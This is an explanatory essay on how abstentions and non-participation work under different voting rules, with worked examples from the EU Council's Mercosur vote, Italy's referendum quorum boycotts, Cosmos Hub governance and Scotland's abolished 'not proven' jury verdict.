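In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws. The Council adopts about 80% of these laws by *qualified majority*, which requires yes votes from at least 55% of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Both percentages are calculated from all member states, including those that abstain, so an abstention counts as a vote against, as the Council's *Qualified majority* explains.

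At least four states must vote no or abstain to block a proposal, so 24 yes votes are enough even if the other three states have more than 35% of the EU's population.

Unlike an abstention, non-participation doesn't count as a no. Some states have opted out of certain policies, such as the euro, and don't vote on them, so the 55% and 65% thresholds apply only to the participating states.

On 9 January 2026, EU member states voted on a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, after more than 25 years of negotiations. Their ambassadors met that day and agreed to complete the vote in writing. The ballot, the Council of the EU's *EU-Mercosur Agreements* (2026), contained four questions, each followed by "Please answer YES, NO or ABSTENTION". Governments had until 5 p.m. to reply. According to Reuters' *EU states back record South America trade deal after 25 years* (2026), 21 states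 were in favour, Austria, France, Hungary, Ireland and Poland were against, and Belgium abstained.

Belgium had the same difficulty as a divided German coalition, because it has one vote in the Council and can't divide it. Its agriculture minister had announced the abstention weeks earlier, after a meeting confirmed that federal and regional authorities disagreed (The Brussels Times, *Belgium confirms it will abstain on EU–Mercosur trade deal*, 2025). He expected the agreement to help makers of machinery and textiles, among others, and possibly to hurt beef and sugar producers.

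Romano (2026), in *Mercosur, the next steps after the painful green light from the Twenty-Seven*, puts the 21 states' share of the population at 68.8%. The official figures for 2026 give about 68.6%. They put Belgium at 2.63% and Italy at 13.19% (Council of the EU, 2025). These shares make it possible to calculate how different votes would have changed the result, both under the actual rule and under one that excludes abstainers from both the state and population totals.

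| Votes | Yes share, all members | Result | Yes share, votes for and against only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium abstains (actual vote) | 21 of 27 states, 68.6% of population | passes | 21 of 26 states, 70.5% | passes |
| Belgium votes yes | 22 of 27, 71.2% | passes | 22 of 27, 71.2% | passes |
| Belgium votes no | 21 of 27, 68.6% | passes | 21 of 27, 68.6% | passes |
| Belgium and Italy abstain | 20 of 27, 55.4% | fails | 20 of 25, 65.8% | passes |
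| Belgium abstains, Italy votes no | 20 of 27, 55.4% | fails | 20 of 26, 56.9% | fails |

Belgium's vote could not have changed the result, and under the actual rule its abstention gave exactly the same figures as a no. The pivotal vote was Italy's, which had opposed the agreement in December but supported it after the European Commission offered farmers further concessions. If Italy had abstained instead, the agreement would have failed, although the same votes would have narrowly passed it if abstentions didn't count. Supporters therefore needed a yes from Italy, which strengthened its bargaining position.

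### Unanimity and ways of standing aside

The Council must decide unanimously on matters that governments consider sensitive, including foreign policy and the admission of new members. In these votes an abstention "does not prevent a decision from being taken", according to the Council of the EU's *Unanimity*. Eurofound's *Council voting procedure* traces the rule to Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If the Mercosur agreement had needed unanimity, any one of the five noes would have blocked it, but Belgium's abstention would not have. The agreement would have passed even if all six states had abstained.

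An abstention in the Council thus has the effect of a no under one rule and a yes under the other. Birkmeier and colleagues describe an older case where abstentions helped the yes side. In 1802, more people voted no than yes on a proposed Swiss constitution, but the notables behind it counted the abstentions as yeses, and it came into force. The EU's rule is easier to defend, because governments know it before they vote and any of them can still block the decision by voting no.

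A state that abstains in the ordinary way is still bound by the decision. In foreign policy, it can avoid this through *constructive abstention*, which means abstaining with a formal declaration under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union. The state then doesn't have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU, as EUR-Lex's *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)* explains. It must also avoid anything likely to hinder EU action based on the decision, and the other states must respect its position.

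Under the treaty, constructive abstentions block a decision if they come from at least a third of the member states and those states have at least a third of the EU's population. With 27 members, that means at least nine states. Ordinary abstentions don't count towards this threshold.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the exemption reaches. Some foreign-policy decisions come with a separate EU regulation that carries them out. On one reading of the treaties, a constructive abstainer is exempt from the decision but still bound by the regulation, so the exemption would have little practical effect.

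Hungary stood aside in a different way in December 2023, at a meeting of the European Council, which consists mainly of the heads of state and government. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán opposed accession talks with Ukraine and could have prevented them by voting no, but he left the room instead. The other leaders agreed to open talks with Ukraine and Moldova and to make Georgia a candidate. Hungary did block financial aid for Ukraine at the same summit.

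Commentators called the manoeuvre "constructive absence". It had the same effect on the decision as an abstention, so its appeal was probably political. A leader who was out of the room can more easily say he had no part in what the others decided.

### What each count protects

The argument for keeping abstainers in the base is that a decision binding everyone should have broad, explicit support. If the Bundesrat only compared yes with no, one small state could pass a motion by 3 votes to 0 while the other fifteen abstained. In the Mercosur example with Italy and Belgium abstaining, if abstainers were left out of the base, the agreement would have passed with the support of governments representing 55.4% of the population. Anyone who thinks 65% is the right requirement for such an agreement has reason to keep abstainers in the base.

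Counting abstentions as no favors the default outcome, however, which isn't always the cautious one. When the Bundesrat votes on whether to seek mediation, the Bundestag's law goes ahead by default. The rule also lets a government help defeat a proposal without openly opposing it. State parliaments may call their governments to account for their votes in the Bundesrat, but a minister who has abstained can cite the coalition agreement as the reason.

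The argument for comparing only yes and no votes is strongest when a voter is a divided group that must cast a single vote. When Belgium abstained on the Mercosur agreement, its authorities had not jointly decided to oppose it, and the same is true of the partners in a German coalition that abstains on a motion. Counting such an abstention as a no treats the group as having decided to oppose.

A rule can also set a minimum number of yes votes, as the Greek parliament's does. If the Bundesrat required more yes votes than no votes, and yes votes making up at least a quarter of all votes (18), a proposal could not pass by 3 to 0, but most abstentions would still be neutral.

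Any such reform might change how often states abstain, which the model of random voting holds fixed. At present, a coalition partner who opposes consent to a bill can agree to abstain, because an abstention has the same effect as a no. If abstentions became neutral, that partner would have a reason to insist on voting no, and the other partner would have less to lose by agreeing to abstain. Some of the deadlock that Schäuble wanted to remove from the Bundesrat could then reappear in the state cabinets.

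## Italy's referendums: staying home to defeat a proposal

In an Italian referendum on repealing a law, opponents of repeal can do more to save the law by staying home than by voting no. In the EU Council, by contrast, a government's abstention usually has the same effect as a no vote.

Article 75 of Italy's constitution lets 500,000 electors or five regional councils call a referendum on repealing all or part of a law. A yes is a vote for repeal. According to the interior ministry's guide, *Dossier referendum 2026* (Ministero dell'Interno, 2026), repeal requires more than half of all electors to take part and more than half of the valid votes to be yes. Blank and spoiled ballots count towards turnout but not as valid votes. If turnout falls short, the vote is void and the law stays.

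A person who goes to the polling station but refuses the ballot paper does not count as having taken part. According to ministry instructions that LaPresse (2025) reviewed, staff must record that the person is not voting. When there are several questions, electors may take some ballots and refuse others, and they count towards turnout only for the ballots they take. An elector who casts a blank ballot also supports neither side, but does count towards turnout and so helps to make the vote valid.

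### The sixth opponent

Suppose there are 100 electors and the quorum is 51. Repeal has 45 supporters, who all vote, and 20 opponents. The other 35 electors don't care and stay at home.

| Opponents who vote | Turnout | Yes to no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 to 0 | void, law stays |
| 5 | 50 | 45 to 5 | void, law stays |
| 6 | 51 | 45 to 6 | repeal |
| 20 | 65 | 45 to 20 | repeal |

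The opponents lose by 45 to 20 if they all vote, but win if they all stay at home. Up to five can vote without changing that result. A sixth would bring turnout to 51, which is enough to make the referendum valid, and the law would be repealed.

This is the *no-show paradox*. The rule violates *participation*, the requirement that a voter who votes for the side she prefers should never get a worse result than if she had stayed home. It does satisfy a weaker requirement. Switching a vote from no to yes can never save the law, because turnout stays the same and the yes side gains. The problem arises only when someone votes no instead of staying home.

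Supporters of repeal don't face this dilemma, because a yes vote raises both the turnout and the yes share. Opponents have to guess what others will do. If the other electors have cast 30 yes votes and 29 no votes, the quorum is already met. One more no would produce a tie and save the law, so an opponent who stayed home would have let the repeal pass.

### Four options without a fixed order

Côrte-Real and Pereira (2004), in *The Voter Who Wasn't There*, showed that a turnout quorum produces the no-show paradox. Their model gives voters three options and treats abstaining and staying at home as the same. Laruelle and Valenciano, in *Quaternary dichotomous voting rules*, separate the two, so each voter can vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay at home. They present this as a general model that covers most real rules for accepting or rejecting a proposal.

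In the four-option model, a majority rule with a turnout quorum becomes two separate scores, and a proposal passes only if both are above zero. For Italy's rule the weights are:

| | Yes | Blank ballot | No | Staying home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority score | +½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| Quorum score | +½ | +½ | +½ | −½ |

If all 20 opponents vote, the majority score is 22½ − 10 = 12½ and the quorum score is 32½ − 17½ = 15, so repeal passes. If they all stay at home, the majority score rises to 22½, but the quorum score drops to 22½ − 27½ = −5, and the vote is void. An opponent who votes no instead of staying at home lowers the majority score by half a point and raises the quorum score by one point. Either change can decide the result, so neither choice is always worse for the proposal.

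Machover and Felsenthal's ternary voting games can't describe such a rule, because they require the options to be ranked in a single order from no to yes. Most of the rules in Laruelle and Valenciano's survey meet this requirement. The exceptions combine a turnout quorum with a majority of the votes cast or of the members present, and they are common in parliaments, including both chambers of Italy's.

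Electors with no preference can still affect the result. A blank ballot never hurts repeal and sometimes helps it. If the 20 opponents stay at home and six of the 35 indifferent electors hand in blank papers, turnout reaches 51 and repeal passes by 45 to 0. Staying at home isn't neutral either, since it lowers the quorum score. An indifferent elector has a neutral option only when she can be sure that the quorum is out of reach or already met.

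### How the boycott came to work

The jurist Giuseppe Guarino foresaw the tactic in 1948, the year the constitution came into force and 26 years before the first repeal referendum. He pointed out that supporters of a law would have "a very simple means" of making a referendum fail, namely not voting (quoted in Blando, 2025, *Fra astensionismo e voce al popolo*).

For a long time the tactic was risky, because most people voted in every election and referendum. EUIdeas' *Stay home, stay silent* (2025) recalls that in 1991 Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader, urged Italians not to take part in a referendum on the electoral system. Turnout was 62.5%, and 95.6% of the valid votes were yes, a larger share than if the supporters who followed his advice had voted no.

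The referendum of 18 April 1999, on abolishing the party-list vote for the Chamber of Deputies, failed even though 91.5% of the valid votes were yes. Turnout was 49.58%, about 207,000 people short of half. More than 21 million people had voted for the change, roughly 43% of the electorate. According to *Referendum 2025* (2025), an analysis by Istituto Cattaneo, a research foundation in Bologna, the quorum failed essentially because the rolls included many citizens living abroad who don't vote in referendums. The quorum was calculated from everyone on the rolls, so their absence counted against repeal whatever they thought of it.

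The foundation argues that parties learned in 1999 how few voters they needed to persuade to stay home, because people who never vote also help keep turnout below the quorum. Before that year, two of ten rounds of repeal referendums had missed the quorum. Since then, seven of eight have missed it. The exception came in 2011, when voters from across the parties turned out for questions on nuclear power and water.

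### June 2025

On 8 and 9 June 2025 Italians voted on five repeal questions. Four concerned employment law, and the trade union federation CGIL had promoted them. The fifth would have let adults from outside the EU apply for citizenship after five years of residence instead of ten.

The main governing parties opposed all five proposals and asked their supporters to stay away. The president of the Senate, Ignazio La Russa, promised to "campaign so that people stay at home", and Deputy Prime Minister Antonio Tajani spoke of "political abstentionism", according to L'Unione Sarda's *Referendum of June 8 and 9, La Russa*. "Abstentionism" is the usual term in Italy, although a voter who stays at home does not record an abstention. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said she would go to the polling station but not take a ballot paper (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, Meloni* (2025)). She did so, and under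 the ministry's instructions she counted as absent.

The boycott infuriated opposition leaders. Elly Schlein of the Democratic Party called it a betrayal of the constitutional principle that voting is a civic duty, according to NHPR's *Low turnout scuttles Italy referendum on citizenship* (2025), which adds that left-wing leaders had used the same tactic in the past. One jurist argued in *La Repubblica* that La Russa had committed an offence under the electoral law. Blando doubts that, but thinks someone in La Russa's office should have kept quiet.

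These are the official results, including votes from abroad:

| Question | Turnout | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement after unlawful dismissal | 29.83% | 87.57% | 12.43% |
| Compensation for dismissal in small firms | 29.83% | 86.02% | 13.98% |
| Limits on fixed-term contracts | 29.83% | 87.53% | 12.47% |
| Liability for accidents at subcontractors | 29.84% | 85.78% | 14.22% |
| Residence required for citizenship | 29.85% | 65.34% | 34.66% |

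All five votes were void, but the figures allow a rough test of whether the boycott mattered. Out of every 1,000 electors, 298 voted on the first question, about 261 of them yes and 37 no, ignoring a small number of blank and spoiled ballots. A valid result needed 501 voters. If another 203 electors had turned up and all had voted no, the vote would have been valid and repeal would have passed by 261 to 240. The no side needed at least 224 extra voters to prevent that, so a turnout of 203 to 223 more opponents would have caused repeal to pass.

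Opponents didn't need the boycott to defeat the citizenship proposal. About 195 of every 1,000 electors voted yes and 104 voted no. If enough additional opponents had voted to bring turnout above half, they would have won easily. In general, if nobody casts a blank ballot, turning out can hurt opponents only when yes votes exceed half the quorum, which in Italy is a quarter of the electorate.

The governing parties could not have been certain of defeating the first question by campaigning for a no vote. It received about as many yes votes as those parties had won in the 2022 general election, so they would have needed almost all of their supporters to turn out and vote no, whereas a boycott only required them to stay home.

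It is harder to say how many people followed the call. Istituto Cattaneo estimated abstention by party in ten large cities, by comparing results in each polling district with those of the 2024 European election. On the first question, more than 80% of people who had voted for Meloni's party stayed at home in eight of the ten cities. For Democratic Party voters, the estimate was zero in eight of the ten. The zeros can't be literally right, because no party gets all its supporters to the polls, and the foundation says to read the estimates as tendencies. They show a large difference between the two camps, but they don't distinguish conservatives who boycotted from those who had no interest in employment law.

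A successful boycott also weakens the secrecy of the ballot. Polling staff stamp the card of each person who votes. When seven in eight voters choose yes, an employer or a neighbour who learns that someone voted can guess that they probably voted yes.

### March 2026, without a quorum

On 22 and 23 March 2026 Italians voted on a reform of the judiciary that Meloni's government had put through parliament. This was a constitutional referendum under Article 138, which sets no quorum. A reform passes if valid yes votes outnumber valid no votes, so an opponent who stays at home takes one vote away from the no side.

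Opponents of the reform had no reason to boycott the March 2026 referendum. Turnout among residents of Italy was 58.9%, according to Istituto Ixè's *Referendum Costituzionale 22-23 marzo 2026* (2026), nearly twice the turnout nine months earlier. The no side won with 53.75% of the vote according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice* (2026), or 53.25% according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026). Voters abroad favoured the reform, so the lower figure probably includes them.

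Abstention still affected the contest. Istituto Cattaneo's *Il referendum sulla magistratura* (2026) says the outcome had been uncertain because it was unclear whether one side's supporters would stay home more than the other's, and how many people would vote against their party's line. But here each side lost votes when its own supporters stayed home, so both encouraged people to vote.

A constitutional referendum can succeed with less support than a failed referendum to repeal a law. In October 2001 a constitutional reform took effect after a vote with 34% turnout and 64% yes, so at most 22% of electors had supported it. Two years earlier, the support of 43% of electors had not been enough to repeal part of an ordinary electoral law. The rules differ because a constitutional reform has already passed both chambers twice by the time voters see it, whereas a repeal overturns something that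 parliament decided.

### Do quorums reduce turnout?

Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, model a referendum as a contest between two groups that each work to get their supporters to vote. They find that a quorum can reduce turnout so much that expected turnout would exceed the required level only if there were no quorum, which they call the *quorum paradox*. The 100 electors above are a simple case, since 65 would vote without a quorum but only 45 vote when the quorum is 51.

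In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (2010), Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães tested a similar prediction, that a quorum induces people to stay at home if they oppose a change and expect to be in the minority. They used data on the referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that were then members of the EU. A turnout quorum was associated with an increase in non-participation of more than ten percentage points.

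Italy has held both kinds of referendum, so they can be compared within one country. Turnout averaged about 31% in the eight rounds of repeal referendums since 2000 and about 54% in the five constitutional referendums over the same period. This gap of 23 points is more than twice the European estimate. The repeal average uses the question with the highest turnout in each round and excludes votes from abroad where the ministry lists them separately.

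The quorum doesn't explain the whole gap. Constitutional reforms tend to be bigger questions than the rules on subcontractors, and in 2016 the parties treated one as a vote on the government. Turnout was only 34% in 2001 without a quorum, while 57% of residents voted in 2011 despite one. A cross-country estimate has a related weakness, because countries with a quorum may differ from the others in ways that also affect turnout. But both comparisons link a quorum to lower turnout, and Italian party leaders openly explained that they were using abstention to defeat proposals, which turnout figures alone can't show.

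### Requiring yes votes instead

An *approval quorum* sets a minimum number of yes votes rather than a minimum turnout. Laruelle and Valenciano, relying on a source from 2004, give the rule for referendums in Germany and Hungary as more yes votes than no votes, with yes votes from at least a quarter of the electorate. (Hungary has since gone back to requiring that half the electorate cast a valid vote.)

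Among the 100 electors, repeal's 45 supporters would supply the required 25 yes votes whatever the 20 opponents did. The opponents would lose by 45 to 0 if they stayed at home and by 45 to 20 if they voted. If repeal had only 30 supporters, 20 opponents would still lose, but they would have a reason to look for the ten more no votes needed for a tie. Voting no can never help repeal pass, because no votes don't count towards the required 25.

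A quarter of all electors is also a natural level for an approval quorum in Italy, because it guarantees the same minimum support as the present rule, which requires more than half to take part. If 51 of 100 electors vote and nobody casts a blank ballot, yes needs at least 26 votes to win. Unlike the present rule, the approval quorum gives opponents no reason to stay home. A quorum of half would be far stricter, because repeal would then need yes votes from a majority of all electors.

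A requirement that one quarter of electors vote yes would have stopped the citizenship question of June 2025, which at most 19.5% of electors supported. The four employment questions would have been close to the limit, with support from between 25.6% and 26.1% of electors before subtracting blank and spoiled ballots. They might still have failed, because under such a rule the governing parties would have campaigned for a no, and many of the people who stayed at home would have voted.

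Laruelle and Valenciano examine other ways to set a minimum. A *weak approval quorum* counts yes votes and abstentions together, and a *rejection quorum* caps the number of no votes. If Italy combined either with a simple majority, opponents could safely vote no. They could also do so if a proposal needed a majority of non-abstaining voters, a base that Laruelle and Valenciano had not found in use anywhere. This rule has a built-in quorum, because a proposal can pass only if yes votes and abstentions together exceed half of the electorate. In the example, 45 yes votes would lose to the 55 electors who voted no or stayed at home. If 15 of the indifferent electors cast blank ballots, the base would shrink to 85 and repeal would pass. Opponents would gain nothing by staying at home, since that would count the same as voting no.

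Some parliaments set their turnout quorum so low that a boycott rarely matters. The British House of Commons needs 40 of its 650 members, so boycotters can void a vote only if fewer than 40 others take part. Turkey's parliament, as of 2010, required a third of its members to be present and a quarter to vote yes. A boycott there could defeat a proposal only when between a quarter and a third of members supported it.

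An approval quorum has drawbacks too. A proposal can win most of the votes and still fail, which may leave its supporters feeling cheated. And if few people are likely to vote yes, opponents still have little reason to turn out. Staying home then doesn't hurt their side, but the campaign will be just as one-sided.

### The case for a turnout quorum

The main reason for Italy's rule, as Blando explains, is that without it a small minority could strike down laws by taking advantage of everybody else's inertia. The concern has become more practical since 2024, when the government opened an online platform for collecting signatures. A referendum requires 500,000 signatures, about 1% of the electorate. The campaign for the citizenship referendum gathered more than 637,000 within a few weeks, mostly online.

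Blando adds that the questions are often technical. The ones in June 2025 asked whether to delete provisions of employment law, and he suspects that few people besides employers and lawyers understood them. A voter who can't judge such a question may reasonably want parliament to decide it, and staying at home is a way to get that result. Blando also doesn't accept that a referendum is more legitimate than a vote in parliament merely because citizens take part directly.

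These are good reasons to demand broad support for a repeal, but an approval quorum would also meet most of them. It would stop a small minority from repealing a law, and it would leave the law in place if too few people understood or cared about the question. A turnout quorum also lets voters reject the referendum itself, as Tajani did when he said that his side did not agree with the proposal to hold it. But the count doesn't show whether people stayed home for that reason or because they were ill or bored, so every absence helps the objectors.

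Falling turnout has made the quorum harder to reach even without a boycott. Blando mentions a proposal, associated with the jurist Augusto Barbera, to base the quorum on the number of people who voted in the last general election. About 64% did so in 2022, so the quorum for residents of Italy would have been about 32% of electors. Turnout among residents in June 2025 was 30.6%, so the votes would still have been void. The change would remove habitual non-voters from the calculation, but opponents of a referendum question would still have a reason to stay at home whenever the quorum was in doubt.

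### Abstaining on the Cosmos Hub

The Cosmos Hub is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain jointly. People who commit their ATOM tokens to securing it can vote on changes, with one vote per token. They can vote yes, no, "no with veto" or abstain. Under the rules in force in 2023, at least 40% of the committed tokens had to vote, and abstentions counted towards that quorum. More than half of the non-abstaining votes had to be yes. A proposal also failed if more than about a third of all votes were "no with veto".

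Proposal 848, which cut the maximum yearly growth of the ATOM supply from 20% to 10%, passed under this rule in November 2023 with about 41% of the votes cast. For that to be a majority of the votes for and against, the two kinds of no together must have received less than 41%, so more than 18% of the votes must have been abstentions. The same shares would have defeated the proposal in the German Bundesrat, where abstentions count toward the total.

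Abstaining on the Cosmos Hub thus has the same effect as casting a blank ballot in Italy, but the Hub lists abstention as an option and many voters choose it, whereas blank papers made up only about 1.5% of the Italian vote in June 2025. A voter who abstains on the Hub because she has no view still helps supporters if the quorum is in doubt. An opponent who wants to void the vote has to cast no vote at all, not even an abstention.

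Boycotting a vote is harder for owners of ATOM than for Italian voters. Most owners delegate their tokens to a validator, one of the operators that run the network, and the validator's vote applies to those tokens unless the owner votes separately. An owner who ignores a proposal may therefore take part in the vote without knowing it, so a boycott works only if validators join in.

Some blockchain software goes further and adjusts the quorum to recent turnout, much as Barbera's proposal would. Zellic's *Component* (2025), part of a security audit, describes such a system by the company All in Bits. The software keeps a running average of participation that gives more weight to recent votes, and sets the quorum at

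minimum + (maximum − minimum) × average participation.

With a minimum quorum of 10% and a maximum of 50%, the quorum would be 14.8% if average participation were 12%, and 30% if it were 50%. The software updates the average after every count, including those voided by a boycott. Opponents can still defeat a proposal by staying away, but doing so lowers the quorum for the next one, though never below the fixed minimum. Under Barbera's version, a boycott would not lower the next quorum, because that quorum depends on turnout at the previous general election.

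## Scotland's "not proven" verdict

Until the end of 2025, a jury in a Scottish criminal trial had three possible verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. The last two were both acquittals, with the same legal effect. After either, prosecutors could not try the accused again for the same offence, except in the rare circumstances that Scotland's double jeopardy law allows. A juror who chose not proven was therefore voting to acquit, unlike an Italian elector who hands in a blank ballot, who supports neither side.

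In *Beyond doubt*, a summary of their case for abolishing the third verdict, Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2025) call it a historical accident. In the 17th century, Scottish juries began to report only whether particular facts were "proven" or "not proven", and the judge then decided whether the accused was guilty. In 1728 juries regained the right to find a person not guilty, but they kept using "not proven" as a second way to acquit. The law never defined the difference. Judges told jurors that both verdicts were acquittals with the same effect, and gave no guidance on how to choose between them.

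### A jury that splits three ways

A Scottish jury has fifteen members, and under the old rules eight had to vote guilty for a conviction. This majority was counted from the whole jury, so every juror who did not vote guilty counted against conviction.

Suppose seven jurors vote guilty, five not proven and three not guilty. Guilty has the most votes but is one short of the eight needed to convict, so the jury acquits. The verdict would presumably be not proven, since more of the acquitting jurors chose it. If the five not proven voters had chosen not guilty, the jury would still have acquitted, by 8 to 7. A juror's choice between the two acquittal verdicts could therefore affect only the name of the verdict.

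But the option could change how many jurors voted guilty. If the jury had only two verdicts, the five would have to choose again, and the result would depend on how many of them chose guilty. The table's last column uses the threshold of ten that Scotland adopted in 2026.

| Of the five, number who choose guilty | Guilty to not guilty | Eight votes needed | Ten votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 8 | acquittal | acquittal |
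| 1 | 8 to 7 | conviction | acquittal |
| 2 | 9 to 6 | conviction | acquittal |
| 3 | 10 to 5 | conviction | conviction |

In principle, none of the five should choose guilty. Jurors may convict only if the prosecution has proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who thinks it hasn't should choose one of the available acquittal verdicts. An unsure juror should therefore acquit, whereas an uninformed voter in an ordinary election may do better to abstain and leave the decision to others. If jurors followed the standard perfectly, a third verdict would not affect convictions.

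### Sixty-four mock juries

The Contempt of Court Act 1981 prohibited researchers from asking real jurors about their deliberations, so the Scottish Government commissioned an experiment with mock juries. Ormston and colleagues ran it in Glasgow and Edinburgh in 2018 and reported the results in *Scottish jury research* (2019).

The researchers recruited people who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender and education, and 863 of them deliberated in 64 juries. Each jury watched an hour-long film of a trial, with actors and a retired judge. Half the juries saw a rape trial in which the accused said that the *complainer*, the Scottish term for an alleged victim, had consented. The other half saw an assault trial in which the accused claimed self-defence. The researchers made both cases finely balanced so that jurors would have reason to discuss the not proven verdict.

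Each jury had two or three verdicts available, had 12 or 15 members, and either needed a simple majority (seven of 12 or eight of 15) or had to try for unanimity. Together with the two trials, this made 16 combinations, with four juries for each. Jurors wrote down which verdict they favoured, deliberated for up to 90 minutes, and then wrote down their view again. After 70 minutes, a jury still trying for unanimity could return a verdict that no more than two members opposed.

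| Jurors | Favoured guilty before deliberating | Favoured guilty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two verdicts available | 38% | 31% |
| Three verdicts available | 28% | 22% |
| 12-member juries | 31% | 21% |
| 15-member juries | 34% | 30% |
| Simple majority required | 32% | 32% |
| Unanimity required | 33% | 20% |

Offering a third verdict changed which verdict jurors favoured before they began deliberating. Among jurors with two verdicts, 62% initially favoured not guilty. Among those with three, 23% favoured not guilty and 50% favoured not proven. Not proven thus drew about 39 percentage points from not guilty and 10 from guilty, so roughly one in five of its supporters would otherwise have voted guilty. In the jury that split 7, 5 and 3, that is one juror, who would have provided the eighth guilty vote needed to convict under the old threshold.

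The effect was clearer in the assault trial, where 25% of jurors who could choose between two verdicts favoured guilty after deliberating, compared with 13% of those who had three. In the rape trial the figures were 37% and 30%, and Ormston and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

Jury size and the required majority mattered only once the jurors began to talk. Most juries, 51 of the 64, started with a majority for acquittal. Jurors who needed unanimity tended to move towards acquittal but were less willing to move towards guilty. Of the six unanimity juries that began with a majority for guilty, one convicted and five could not agree. Of the 25 that began with a majority for acquittal, 24 acquitted. Jurors in juries of 15 changed their minds less often than those in juries of 12, perhaps because more people have to switch to change a larger jury's result.

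The juries' own verdicts show no effect of the third option on convictions. Three of the 32 juries with two verdicts available convicted, as did four of the 32 with three, but with so few juries, only a very large difference would have been detectable. Juries clearly preferred not proven to not guilty, choosing it in 24 of the 26 acquittals where both were available.

### The extra option or the word "proven"

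Ormston and colleagues' review found that earlier experiments gave weaker and less consistent results. In 2007 Smithson and colleagues had 104 people read two short case summaries, and concluded that offering a not proven verdict reduced not guilty verdicts more than guilty ones. The larger study found the same pattern. But only a move from guilty to not proven can turn a conviction into an acquittal, since not guilty and not proven are both acquittals.

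In 2008 Hope and colleagues found that offering a third verdict made no significant difference to convictions among 104 people who judged a sexual assault case alone. They then had 28 small juries consider a different assault case. Of the jurors offered two verdicts, 35% favoured conviction, compared with 22% of those offered three, but the number of verdicts mattered only when the evidence was of moderate strength. This fits the idea that a third verdict attracts people who are torn between convicting and acquitting. A 2019 experiment, in which 128 people listened to two six-minute recordings, again found no significant difference in convictions.

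Curley, Munro and colleagues (2022), in *Proven and not proven*, tested whether the number of verdicts or their names made the difference. They showed 227 people a film of a murder trial and gave each person one of three sets of verdicts to choose from.

| Verdicts available | Jurors | Voted to convict |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, not guilty | 78 | 46 (59%) |
| Guilty, not guilty, not proven | 79 | 28 (35%) |
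| Proven, not proven | 70 | 20 (29%) |

Convictions were about as rare when jurors chose between proven and not proven as when they had three verdicts. If not proven attracted votes only because it lay between guilty and not guilty, convictions should have risen, since the two-verdict choice has no middle option. The wording therefore seems to matter. Curley and colleagues suggest that "proven" directs jurors to the evidence and away from an impression of guilt. A juror who suspects the accused may also find it easier to call the case not proven than to call him not guilty. Many jurors in Ormston and colleagues' study thought not proven was for someone who was probably guilty but whose guilt the evidence had not established.

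One of the 2022 results is hard to reconcile with either explanation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical participant wanted a certainty of 99 before voting "guilty" but only 95 before voting "proven". That should have made participants more willing to convict with a "proven" vote. The standard of proof people say they use may not be a good guide to how they vote.

### How far mock juries resemble real ones

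Mock jurors know that their verdict won't send anyone to prison. In the 2022 experiment, they also decided alone and online. Ormston and colleagues' juries deliberated, but they saw only two trials, both scripted to be close, whereas real trials vary much more. In 2017–18, not proven verdicts made up 17% of acquittals in Scottish courts, compared with 92% of acquittals by the mock juries that had the option. The real share was higher in serious cases, at 26% for homicide and 35% for rape and attempted rape.

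Ormston and colleagues therefore say that removing the verdict might lead to more convictions, but decline to estimate how many. Lorimer reports in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* that JUSTICE Scotland, a law reform group, thought the findings should not be the basis for changing any part of the jury system. Research at University College London has also cast doubt on mock juries as a guide to real jurors' attitudes, according to Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths*. These are good reasons to distrust the percentages, but weaker reasons to doubt the direction of the effect in close cases, because the study compared people who watched the same trial in the same artificial setting.

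### Arguments over the verdict

Defenders of the verdict argued that it protected innocent people from conviction. The experiments partly support this, since a smaller share of jurors voted guilty when they had the option. But Chalmers and colleagues reply that the verdict may equally have acquitted people who had committed the crime. They add that others had used the verdict's existence to justify not introducing better safeguards.

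The verdict also seemed to let juries convey more information. "Not guilty" alone may mean that the jury believes the accused is innocent or only that it has doubts. A third verdict could distinguish the two, and in a rape trial it could let the complainer know that the jury had not disbelieved her. This would require jurors and their audience to agree on what "not proven" meant, but the mock jurors understood it in different ways. Chalmers and colleagues concluded from interviews with complainers whose cases had ended in that verdict that complainers often took a different message from it than jurors thought they were sending.

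Many lawyers liked the emphasis on proof. In a small survey of legal professionals, 45 respondents (60%) wanted to keep not proven and 25 wanted to abolish it, according to Holyrood's *Majority of legal profession would support move to proven/not proven verdict*. Most would have chosen only proven and not proven if they were designing the system from scratch. Chalmers and colleagues object that a jury does more than establish facts. It may have to judge whether someone used reasonable force in self-defence, for example, and "not proven" is an awkward answer to that question. Within the profession, Lord Wheatley called the verdict "indefensible in logic", as quoted in Chalmers, Leverick and Munro's *Not proven*.

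Supporters of abolition said the verdict stigmatised people whom the law presumes innocent. The mock jurors regarded it as a lesser acquittal, in which "you walk away innocent, but everybody knows". Chalmers and colleagues concede that nobody has measured how much stigma acquitted people experience, and argue from the principle that an acquittal should carry none. One could answer that abolition spreads the suspicion to everyone acquitted instead of removing it, because jurors can no longer reserve "not guilty" for people they think are innocent.

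Critics also complained that jurors used the verdict as a compromise to avoid arguing the case out. Chalmers and colleagues report that some mock jurors did so, but having the option made little difference to how long the juries deliberated or how many points of evidence they raised. Among juries that had to be unanimous, five of the 16 with two verdicts available failed to agree, compared with two of the 16 with three. A compromise option would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small. Real Scottish juries had less need to compromise, because eight votes were enough to convict and anything less meant acquittal.

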